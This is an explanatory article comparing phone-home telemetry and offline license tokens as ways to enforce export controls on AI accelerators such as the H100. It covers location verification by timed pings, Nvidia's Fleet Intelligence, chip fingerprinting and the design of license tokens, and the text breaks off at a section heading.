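# Chips That Report Versus Chips That Only Receive Licenses: Phone-Home Telemetry and Offline License Tokens in AI Chip Governance

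## What is the difference between a chip that reports and a chip that needs a license?

Hardware-enabled governance means building rules about artificial intelligence into AI chips, the data-center accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run AI models. Two designs recur in the proposals. A reporting chip sends signed information about its location, state or use to an authority, usually a government regulator. A license-only chip works only while it holds a valid license, and it transmits nothing to the authority. The technical literature often calls the first approach phone-home telemetry and the second offline licensing.

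### Why governments look to chips

Chips are easier to police than most other ingredients of an AI system because they are physical, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it abroad in minutes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs draw conspicuous amounts of power, that sellers can deny chips to particular buyers, and that a count of arithmetic operations gives a rough measure of what a buyer could do with them.

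Few companies make these chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain that relies mainly on Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication, and ASML and a few others for manufacturing equipment. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other chips unaffected.

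The United States has used this leverage since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later. But the rules apply at the point of sale. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, neither exporters nor the department can reliably tell who holds a chip after it is exported. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and at each handover it could be diverted, meaning moved to a place or user its export approval does not cover. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

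The scale of chip smuggling is uncertain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. That is consistent with Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips and a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000.

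That interval is wide because the researchers had to estimate how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, added up the diversion cases in indictments and press investigations and got about 157,000 chips. Two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of those, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Roughly two-thirds of the chips in the central estimate are therefore inferred. The researchers assumed that between a tenth and four-fifths of all diversion had been detected, with a quarter as their best guess. They also estimated sales by vendors inside China, and the two ranges overlapped. The overlap gives the estimate some support, though both calculations rely partly on the same journalism.

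Public records show only a small fraction of chip diversion. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth a total of about $13.4 million. The Supermicro indictment alone alleges $2.5 billion.

### The security ideas behind both designs

Both designs depend on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key, a long secret number, and shares a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

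A reporting chip signs its reports and the authority checks the signatures, while a license-only chip checks the authority's signatures on licenses. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that a chip that only checks signatures doesn't need to hold a secret, so an attacker who cuts it open finds none to steal.

A reporting chip needs a secret private key, called a device key, that exists only inside that chip. The manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key, so a signature identifies the chip that made it. The scheme fails if owners can read the device key, because an owner could then load it onto a stand-in chip in a permitted country, which would answer the authority while the real chip ran somewhere else.

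A signature proves who signed a message but not when, so somebody could record a valid message and replay it a year later. To prevent this, the checking side generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a signed reply that covers that number. Petrie calculates that a 128-bit nonce has about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching the nonce in any of 36 trillion earlier licenses.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its hardware. A rule written in firmware works only if the owner cannot replace the firmware. Secure boot enforces this by checking at every start that the manufacturer signed the code, and the chip does not start if the check fails. Attestation lets outsiders check the chip too. The chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running with its device key. Such checks are already in use. Google, for example, remotely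 verifies that the chips in its data centers remain uncompromised.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a site's computers and the outside world. Operators of sensitive facilities use air gaps to keep out intruders and prevent leaks, and data crosses only when a person carries it. Signatures remain valid when someone carries data across, but carrying it by hand doesn't preserve the timing that some reporting designs depend on.

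### Which way information flows, and what silence does

A reporting chip sends information to an outside authority. In ping-based location verification, for example, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply, which sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. The proposed Chip Security Act in the US Congress would require some kind of location verification. If the replies stop, the authority has a warning. Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argue that a large number of chips going silent at once would itself alert officials to an evasion attempt. One silent chip is much weaker evidence, since chips fail and people unplug cables. The warning also doesn't stop the chip, which keeps computing until someone finds it.

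A license-only chip receives license tokens from the authority. These are small signed files that each allow one chip a stated amount of computing or time. In the design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie 2024), a token allows a set number of clock cycles, and the chip halts when it has used them up unless a new token arrives. Petrie explains in a later paper that the chip has to stop by default because withholding an "on" signal works anywhere, while nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection.

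A chip that needs a license can also stop working for innocent owners if their connection fails and they can't renew. Petrie therefore suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a fallback. Longer licenses increase the revocation delay, which is the time between a decision to stop licensing a chip and the chip stopping.

If the 2,400 chips in Malaysia had been reporting chips, their replies would have stopped or slowed once the servers left the country. Officials would have known which buyer to question, but they could not have switched the chips off. If the chips had been license-only, the shell company could have kept requesting tokens from its Malaysian address, and the requests might not have looked odd. But once an inspector found the racks empty, the authority could have stopped issuing tokens, and the chips would have stopped working in China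 when their last tokens ran out.

The two designs also expose owners to different risks. A reporting chip may send more information than the authority promised, or whoever receives the reports may fail to keep them safe. The owner of a license-only chip depends on the license issuer, the body or bodies whose signing key makes tokens valid, to keep issuing them.

License tokens are easy to confuse with export licenses, which are legal permission to ship goods to a particular buyer. A chip doesn't need an export license to run, so it will work even if officials misjudge the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes officially cleared buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses. O'Gara and colleagues treat the digital and legal kinds of license as unrelated. They are technically separate, but a government could link them. For exports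 to places with a high risk of diversion, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends linking early firmware licenses to the terms of the export license, so that a buyer who broke the terms could lose the use of the chips.

### What "transmits nothing" can mean

A chip can send no data itself while its owner reports to the regulator every week. In Petrie's firmware design, owners submit their chips' identification numbers by email or through a web portal, and may also have to state who they are, where the chips are and what they are for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise describes chips that "check in" either digitally or through people. The renewal channel, meaning all the steps for requesting, issuing and delivering new tokens, then carries a good deal of information outward even though none of it comes from the chip. This information is also weaker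 than a chip's own report would be, because the person who enters it can lie.

Some chips may lack secure memory to record used tokens, and for these Petrie proposes a variant in which the chip makes a fresh request at every start-up. The chip generates a random number, the owner forwards it to the issuer, and the issuer signs a reply that is valid only for that number. Petrie's off-switch design always works this way, and its allowance resets to zero whenever the power goes off. The chip has no link to the issuer, but the issuer still receives, at every start-up, a number the chip generated.

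Tokens can also arrive without any request. The issuer needs only a list of chip identification numbers, which the manufacturer could supply, and can then send each buyer tokens with the chips or at regular intervals afterwards. Petrie's design lets a chip store several tokens but does not specify how many. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips can verify licenses locally and offline, and that licenses can be renewed whenever a connection or a physical delivery is available. When tokens are issued in advance, the owner tells the authority nothing after the purchase, but the authority has less control because it cannot recall tokens the owner already holds.

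The most private arrangement would be to publish the tokens. Petrie does not propose this, but his format allows it. Each token works on only one chip, so an issuer could post everyone's tokens in a single public file. If a token took 100 bytes, a file covering a million chips would be 100 megabytes. Owners could download the whole file or receive it by satellite broadcast, and the issuer would not know which of them had done so. The issuer also would not know if a smuggler had downloaded the file to use on stolen chips, and could leave those chips out of the next file only after someone else reported the theft.

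Continuous telemetry is at the opposite end of the scale from published tokens, and a commercial version already exists. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centers, as opt-in software that streams data from a customer's machines to a portal Nvidia hosts. It gathers data on processors, host computers and networking in near real time, and it cannot change any settings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use the service to prove where those chips are. The data goes to the manufacturer, not to a government.

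| Design | What leaves the site | If the channel goes quiet | What the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous telemetry | A near-real-time stream of machine data | The recipient notices; chips keep running | That the software collects only what its maker lists |
| Timed challenge | An occasional signed reply that bounds the chip's distance from a server | The authority has a warning; chips keep running | That officials will not mistake a slow network for smuggling |
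| Request at every start-up | A random number from the chip, forwarded by the owner | Chips halt when the current allowance ends, or at the next power cut | That the issuer answers quickly every time |
| Request for each batch of tokens | Chip identification numbers and whatever else the form asks for | Chips halt when stored tokens run out | That the issuer keeps approving |
| Tokens issued in advance | Nothing after the purchase | Chips halt when stored tokens run out | That the next supply comes |
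| Published tokens | Nothing, including any trace of who took the file | Chips halt when the last published token runs out | That the issuer keeps the chip on the list |

A design that reveals more about a chip does not necessarily give an authority more power to stop it. Fleet Intelligence discloses a great deal but cannot halt any chip, while published tokens could halt every chip on the list without disclosing anything. A design can also do both. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require new AI chips to attest securely to their location in order to function, through an always-on mechanism. Losing contact would then alert the authority and shut down the chip, whether the cause was smuggling or a broken cable.

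## How does a reporting chip work, and what does it reveal?

A reporting chip could send three kinds of report. Monitoring software can stream data about a machine's health and activity, a chip can prove roughly where it is, and it could sign a summary of the computing it has done. Only the monitoring software is a product that customers can already install by following a published manual.

### Operator telemetry

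Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence became generally available on May 13, 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to collect the data. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and customers can write a sample of its output to a local file to see what data it would send out.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the fields the company collects and gives a reason for each. The agent sends a description of the machine once, or when something changes, and the other measurements continually.

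| What the agent sends | Examples | What the receiver could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number and unique ID of each chip; a machine ID that survives restarts | Which physical chip this is, and whether it has moved to another server |
| Network | Host name, private and public internet addresses | The internet provider, and usually the country |
| Software | Versions of the operating system, driver and chip firmware | Whether the machine has known security holes |
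| Power and heat | Watts, total energy, temperatures, clock speeds | How hard and how steadily the site is working |
| Activity | Share of time the tensor cores are busy, by type of arithmetic | Whether the chips are doing AI work |
| Links | Bytes sent over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips | Whether several chips are working on one job |
| Faults | Memory errors, driver errors, failed links | Which chips will soon need replacing |

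The list contains no customer data, program code or models, but the activity figures are still informative. Tensor cores are the circuits that do the matrix arithmetic in AI models. Nvidia reports their integer arithmetic separately because it is useful for studying quantized models, which are compressed to use small whole numbers. Heavy integer activity therefore suggests that a customer is running finished models rather than training new ones.

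The same figures allow a rough estimate of total computation. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in AI training. If 10,000 of them kept their tensor cores busy 40 percent of the time for 90 days, they did at most about 3 × 10^25 operations. The true figure would be lower, since busy tensor cores don't always run at their maximum rate.

The stream is weak evidence against a dishonest owner. Nvidia describes no signature on the power and activity figures, so an owner who controls the server could presumably edit them before they are sent. The chip does sign measurements of its firmware and configuration. The agent requests these from each chip once a day, or on demand, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia offers this check on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper generation,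 which includes the H100.

The location evidence is also thin. The only field that directly indicates a machine's location is its public internet address, and a chip in Shenzhen that routed its traffic through a server in Singapore would show a Singapore address. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* quotes an Nvidia official as saying that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, but the published list has no field for that delay. This matters for the foreign cloud companies that must now use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips are, because an address is much weaker evidence than a timed reply.

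An owner who enrolls must trust Nvidia, its supplier, with a continuous record of how busy its data centers are.

### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification sends far less data and makes it harder to lie. It works in five steps:

1. The trusted server, called a landmark server, generates a nonce, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its device key and sends back the signature.
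3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. The authority checks whether any forbidden place lies within that distance.

The time a signal takes to reach the chip and return limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150*t* kilometers away, since the signal covers the distance twice. Light travels about two-thirds as fast in optical fiber, which lowers the limit to about 100*t* kilometers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the general formula r = ½ρκc, where r is the maximum distance, ρ is the round-trip time, c is the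 speed of light and κ is the fraction of that speed at which the signal travels.

Suppose a chip's export approval covers Singapore, and the chip replies to a landmark there in 5 milliseconds. The chip is at most 750 kilometers from the landmark, or 500 if the signal traveled by fiber. That rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and 26 over a perfectly straight fiber. An actual reply would take longer because cables bend and routers add delays.

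A fast reply does not show that the chip is in Singapore, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, could answer just as fast. This may not matter for export controls on China, where the authority mainly wants to know that the chip isn't in China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, treats this narrower question as a separate problem in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) and thinks chipmakers should probably add a solution as soon as possible. Finding a chip that could be anywhere is harder, and IAPS lists several unsolved difficulties with doing so.

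The method is coarse by design. IAPS puts its precision at between 10 and 1,000 kilometers, while GPS can locate a device to within a few meters. But GPS signals may not reach inside a data center, and an attacker can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

The choice between 100*t* and 150*t* can determine whether a location is ruled out. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore in 20 milliseconds is within 2,000 kilometers of it if the signal went by fiber, which excludes Shenzhen, but within 3,000 kilometers at the full speed of light, which doesn't. Microwave links and laser links between satellites carry signals at close to full speed, so a well-funded smuggler might beat fiber. To be safe, an authority has to use 150*t* and place its landmarks close to the chips. Denser landmarks also narrow the location in practice. The *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* paper located a rented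 Nvidia B200 chip to within 79 kilometers in a region with many landmarks, but an older V100 to within only 298 kilometers where the nearest landmark was farther away.

### Why delay only makes a chip look farther away

Because a reply cannot travel faster than light, a quick one proves that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply proves very little, since the owner may have delayed it. If a smuggler in Shenzhen delayed every reply until 50 milliseconds had passed, the authority would learn only that the chip was within 7,500 kilometers of the landmark.

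Because of this asymmetry, an authority has to ask each owner to show that a chip is close to an approved landmark, and investigate when the owner can't. It cannot put a landmark in Hong Kong and conclude that chips which answer slowly are outside China, because a chip next to the landmark can also answer slowly. IAPS accordingly describes the system as a way for owners to make checkable claims about where their chips are, and says it would not allow invasive monitoring without the owner's participation. An honest owner with a slow network will also fail the test and have to explain why.

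Some proposals go further and try to calculate the chip's position. O'Gara and colleagues describe combining distance estimates from several landmarks, and cite work that searches for the location that best fits them. This works if the owner doesn't tamper with the delays, but an owner who adds 10 milliseconds to the replies to one landmark and 30 to another can move the estimated position. The upper limits on distance remain true, since each circle around a landmark still contains the chip, but the circles become too large to be of much use.

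Smugglers could make a chip look closer than it is if the authority converts response time to distance using typical internet speeds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that they could shorten response times with dark fiber, meaning private cable that carries no other traffic. An authority that assumed 50 kilometers per millisecond of round trip, based on ordinary traffic, would calculate a distance of 1,300 kilometers from a 26-millisecond reply sent over private cable from Shenzhen, and would accept it. The 150*t* limit doesn't have this weakness, but it produces larger circles and requires more landmarks.

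An attacker who takes over a landmark server can defeat any of these conversions by making the server record whatever time they choose, so the landmarks need to be protected as carefully as the chips.

### What if someone copies the device key?

All of this assumes the owner hasn't copied the device key to a stand-in machine in Singapore, which would answer every challenge on time with a valid signature.

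*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) suggests that an attacker could extract the keys from an Nvidia chip using laboratory tools such as focused ion beams, which can cut into a circuit. Nvidia stores the keys as part of Confidential Compute, a set of features that protect a customer's data from the cloud company hosting it. It did not design those features to resist advanced attacks by someone holding the chip.

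They propose identifying a chip by tiny physical differences from manufacturing instead. Their test program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it, which is characteristic of the chip. Before sale, the manufacturer would run the program with many different starting numbers, called seeds, and keep the resulting fingerprints. Later, a landmark server would send one of those seeds, and the chip would have to return the matching fingerprint. Each seed would be used only once, like a nonce.

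Tee and Happel tested the idea on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs (95 percent confidence interval, 98.5 to 100 percent).

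That is good accuracy for 24 chips, but a registry might hold millions, and the chance that two look alike grows with the number of chips. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips age, warm up or travel.

Timing could be a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who made it 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, more than the 26 milliseconds a signal needs to go from Singapore to Shenzhen and back over straight fiber. Tee and Happel mention overclocking, which means running a chip above its normal speed, as one way to gain time, but they leave measuring the possible gain to later tests. Until someone runs those tests, fingerprints are better evidence of which chip answered than of where it is.

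Storing the records would be manageable. One challenge a day for five years needs 1,825 seeds per chip. At eight recorded runs per seed, the factory would have to run each chip for about twelve hours before selling it.

### Does it work, and what would it cost?

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype has worked on Nvidia's H100. The H100 is an older chip, and buyers own a great many of them, which suggests that many chips already sold have the hardware needed to sign a timed challenge. But a prototype with cooperative owners doesn't show how well the system would work against a smuggler.

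Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The 2024 IAPS report gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. The higher figures are safer for planning, and they are still small compared with the value of smuggled chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, a year of running landmarks at the high estimate would cost as much as about 330 chips.

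The number of landmarks the network needs is less settled. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) cites a range of 39 to 500 from a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The range is wide because the number depends on how precise the authority wants to be and how many regions it covers. Confirming that chips in a few large data-center hubs are not in China takes far fewer landmarks than telling Malaysia from Singapore.

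Estimates also differ on how soon this could happen. Avellar and Grunewald include it among methods that governments could have working in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years. It also cautions that the H100 probably isn't secure enough against firmware rollback, in which an owner reinstalls an older version without the new rules, so new chips could be necessary. If that is right, the H100s already abroad would be the hardest to cover, since a determined owner could undo the update.

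### Pings compared with inspectors

The most thorough comparison of ways to locate chips is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise described it in the interview with Tavenner. The study looked at five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the data center
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends in chips
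- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, guessing from the networks a chip connects to, and timed pings

CSET judged each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Fleet Intelligence seems to fit CSET's category of inventory management tools, and its unsigned measurements illustrate the security problem.

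The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of the two remaining methods and the number of diverted chips each would catch. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Each scenario is a different set of assumptions fed into one model, not an observation of real smugglers, so the number of scenarios is weaker evidence than it may seem. But a result that holds under every set of assumptions tried is fairly robust to an error in any one of them. The result also makes sense because, once the servers are running, challenging another thousand chips costs almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel.

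Inspections can also be fooled. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants shipped the real servers to China and filled racks with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. A timed challenge would have exposed the alleged scheme, because the replicas could not have signed a nonce unless the smugglers had also extracted the keys.

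CSET still doesn't recommend pings alone. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the method has serious limitations but could deter some smuggling, though exactly how much is unknowable. He sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. The study would initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, has drawn attention to other weaknesses that the study acknowledges. Some controlled chips lack the secure enclave, the isolated part of the chip that holds the keys, and chips can lose their connection. CSET chose to put the signing in firmware as a compromise between ordinary software, which is cheapest and least secure, and dedicated hardware, which is most secure but would not cover chips already sold.

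In his R Street analysis, Mark Dalton objects that giving the enclave a path to the network would open a new way to attack every chip. But a timed challenge needs only the exchange already used in attestation, in which the enclave takes in a random number and gives out a signature while the host computer handles the network. The danger grows if engineers add features beyond that exchange. Dalton also worries that attackers could flood the landmark servers with traffic, a risk that applies to any design.

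### What do the pings give away?

A single reply contains a signature over a random number. The receiver also learns the chip's identity, the internet address the reply came from, the time of day and the delay. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location verification, argues that this reveals nothing about a chip's models, data or computations, and that companies such as Nvidia already collect far more from their customers. The Fleet Intelligence list supports the second claim.

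A long series of replies from many chips reveals more than a single reply, including when the chips are running and how many are in one place. IAPS points out that a regulator could use location data to spot large clusters, which might indicate training, and to roughly estimate the size of the model. A sudden change in a chip's usual reply delay may mean that someone has moved it, though a change in the network can also alter the delay.

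Whoever runs the landmark servers receives the data. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chip manufacturers would build and run the servers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, would periodically ask exporters or owners to start a check. The government would see the results for the chips it asked about, and the manufacturer would hold the full log, so the owner has to trust both. The checks are useful only if someone also keeps a registry of where each chip is supposed to be, and that registry may be more sensitive than the pings.

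### Signed summaries of computing

Knowing that a chip is in a permitted location does not reveal what it is doing there. To enforce rules on how AI developers use chips, such as a limit on the computing used for one model, an authority would want the chip to sign a statement about its work. Such statements are still a research idea. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unanswered whether a secure enclave can reliably attest to the data a chip is processing, and how anyone could verify computing use without one. Nvidia's signed checks cover a chip's firmware and configuration, but not the work it has done.

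A minimal summary would need only the chip's identity, the start and end of the reporting period, the number of operations, the number of bytes exchanged with other chips, the firmware version and a serial number for the report. The chip would sign the summary with its device key, and the owner would forward it to a regulator or an auditor, perhaps once a month. The serial number would let the receiver see when a report is missing.

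The chip's own circuits or protected firmware would have to do the counting. If the owner's software supplied the total and the chip signed it, the signature would prove only that the owner had entered that number.

An H100 running at full speed for a day does at most about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, so 10,000 of them can do about 8.6 × 10^25 in 100 days. If their signed totals add up to nearly that, the chips were busy almost the whole time. But the sum doesn't show whether they trained one very large model or a thousand small ones, and a limit on training would usually apply to each model. Traffic between chips is an ambiguous clue. Chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, but companies also create traffic when they spread a large finished model over several chips to serve customers.

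Closing the gap requires more detail. The chips could sign a list of the others they worked with, or a fingerprint of the model at intervals, so that an auditor could link the totals to one training run. Each addition reveals more about the developer's business to the receiver, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* asks how to keep such tools from enabling unnecessarily broad surveillance. The minimal version, one signed total a month, reveals much less than the near-real-time stream that many data centers may already be sending to Nvidia. It is also better evidence, provided that the counter is sound.

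### When a chip stops answering

None of these reports stops a chip. When Nvidia announced its monitoring service, it said that its chips have no kill switches, and a landmark server can only record a failed check. The authority then has to question the buyer, send an inspector, bring charges or refuse further sales. IAPS suggests that regulators could later add region locking, which would disable or slow down a chip that could not verify its location.

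A chip that a smuggler unplugs stops reporting, just as a broken chip does, so the authority can't tell from the missing reports which happened. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a registry of one million chips would lose about 4,500 a year to ordinary failures. A smuggler who took a dozen chips a month from different sites could hide them among those failures.

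Landmark servers also cannot reach chips that have not been installed, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method would miss diversion during shipping and storage. An authority could require every exported chip to give its first reply by a set date, but this check would not reveal smuggling before then. Chips in an air-gapped facility would never reply, even if their owner had followed every rule.

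## How does a chip that only receives licenses work?

Two reports brought chips that only receive licenses into the debate over export controls in January 2024, soon after the Commerce Department asked for technical ideas to support its chip rules.

Any licensing scheme needs three parts: a license that states an allowance, a meter that counts how much of it the chip has used, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance is gone. O'Gara and colleagues take these parts from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organization.

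The other proposal came from CNAS, which called it an operating license and compared it to the product keys that unlock paid software. A security module on each chip would block the chip unless it had a current license and current firmware. If someone found a security flaw in the firmware, owners would have to install the repaired version to keep using their chips. CNAS thought leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

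Three months later, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version that a chipmaker could send to existing chips as a firmware update. He guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, though these estimates are rough because chipmakers don't publish the details of their architectures. He was optimistic partly because Nvidia had attempted something harder in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on its gaming chips. That restriction had to tell mining apart from other work, while a license only has to turn the whole chip on or off.

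### What a token contains

A license token has four fields. In Petrie's example, a token allows one chip to run for 10^15 clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps the chip's circuits in step.

| Field | What the chip checks | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | It matches the chip's own ID | An owner unlocking thousands of chips with one token |
| License ID | It is higher than any ID the chip has used | An owner loading an old token again |
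| Allowed clock cycles | The number is reasonable, for example not negative | A faulty token giving a chip a nonsensical allowance |
| Signature | It matches the regulator's public key | An owner writing or editing tokens |

The check on the number of cycles mainly protects against mistakes by the issuer, because an owner who changed the number would invalidate the signature. Without the check, software could misread a negative number as an enormous positive one, so a single mistake could unlock a chip permanently.

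The rule about license IDs saves memory because the chip has to remember only the highest ID it has used, not every token it has seen. But the owner must load tokens in order. If a chip accepts token 12 before token 11, it will reject token 11.

The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from changes. The scheme therefore depends on keeping two private keys secret. Anyone with the regulator's private key can issue tokens, and anyone with the manufacturer's can sign firmware that accepts a different regulator's licenses or ignores licenses.

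### What the chip does with a token

After secure boot, the chip goes through four steps:

1. It searches its memory for a token that passes all four checks.
2. If it finds none, it shows an error message asking for more tokens and does no computing until the owner loads a valid one.
3. If it finds one, it records the license ID as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
4. While it runs, it subtracts clock cycles from the meter. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and goes back to step 1.

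The chip marks a token as used before any computing starts and won't accept the same token twice. The meter reading disappears when the power goes off, so the owner loses whatever was left on the token. Marking tokens only when they were empty would avoid the loss, but it would let an owner run the chip until the meter was almost at zero, cut the power and load the same token again. Petrie notes that a chip could keep the remainder safely if it had memory that it could rewrite but the owner couldn't.

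When many chips train a model together, one that halts for lack of a token can stall the rest. If a delivery error left one chip in a thousand without a token, ten chips could hold up a training run on 10,000. Petrie would therefore let each chip store several tokens and move to the next one without a pause. He expects owners to automate most of the loading.

Signing enough tokens is easy, since a regulator that sent a million chips one token a week would sign fewer than two a second on average. Checking them should also scale to the hundreds of thousands of chips that O'Gara and colleagues ask about, because each chip checks only its own tokens. Getting the right token to the right chip on time seems harder. Petrie suggests that chipmakers could distribute the tokens from their existing servers. He would probably not let them decide who gets one, since they might approve doubtful customers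 to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal.

In this basic form, the authority learns only what the owner enters when requesting tokens. The owner must trust the firmware to count correctly and the issuer to keep sending tokens.

### What should the meter count?

The RAND report listed several quantities that a chip could count, each of which has a weakness. O'Gara and colleagues note that modern chips already track many of these quantities.

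| Meter | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has been in use | An idle chip can use up its allowance like a busy one |
| Floating-point operations | High-accuracy matrix arithmetic | An owner can move work to integer arithmetic |
| Integer operations | Fast, less exact matrix arithmetic | An owner can move work to floating-point arithmetic |
| Memory traffic | Movement of model weights and training data | The amount varies with the design of the model |
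| Traffic between chips | Work spread across many chips | It misses work that fits on one chip |
| Energy | How hard the hardware is working | An owner can stretch the allowance by lowering the power |
| Calendar time | Days since the license began | The chip needs a clock that runs while the power is off |

Petrie chose to measure use in clock cycles because they track how long a chip has been in use, which is easy to write rules about, and every AI chip can count them. A chip probably also has several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering with one. Petrie wanted only to turn chips on or off, so he did not need to distinguish training a model from running one.

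Energy is a less steady measure. Owners of the H100 PCIe card, one version of the chip, can set its power limit between 200 and 350 watts (Nvidia, 2022). A license for 57 kilowatt-hours would last 6.8 days at 350 watts and 11.9 days at 200. Chips usually do more arithmetic per unit of energy at lower power, so an owner who lowered the limit would also get more computing out of the same license.

Counting operations or memory traffic raises a privacy problem. Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that the H100's full confidential mode disables performance counters because someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A licensing meter could still read such counts inside the chip, but the chipmaker would have to keep them away from everyone else. A count of clock cycles reveals much less about the work.

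O'Gara and colleagues see benefits in using several meters at once. An attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently, and regulators could change the limits if AI training came to depend on different resources. But regulators would then have to set several allowances, and a limit that fits one kind of work may interrupt another.

The chipmaker separately chooses how to restrict a chip whose license has run out. Petrie's chip halts completely, but a chipmaker could instead slow the chip down or restrict one function, such as memory transfers. Slowing does less harm to an honest owner whose renewal is late, but it also leaves a smuggler with useful computing power, since 2,400 chips running at a tenth of their speed do roughly the work of 240.

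### How long should a token last?

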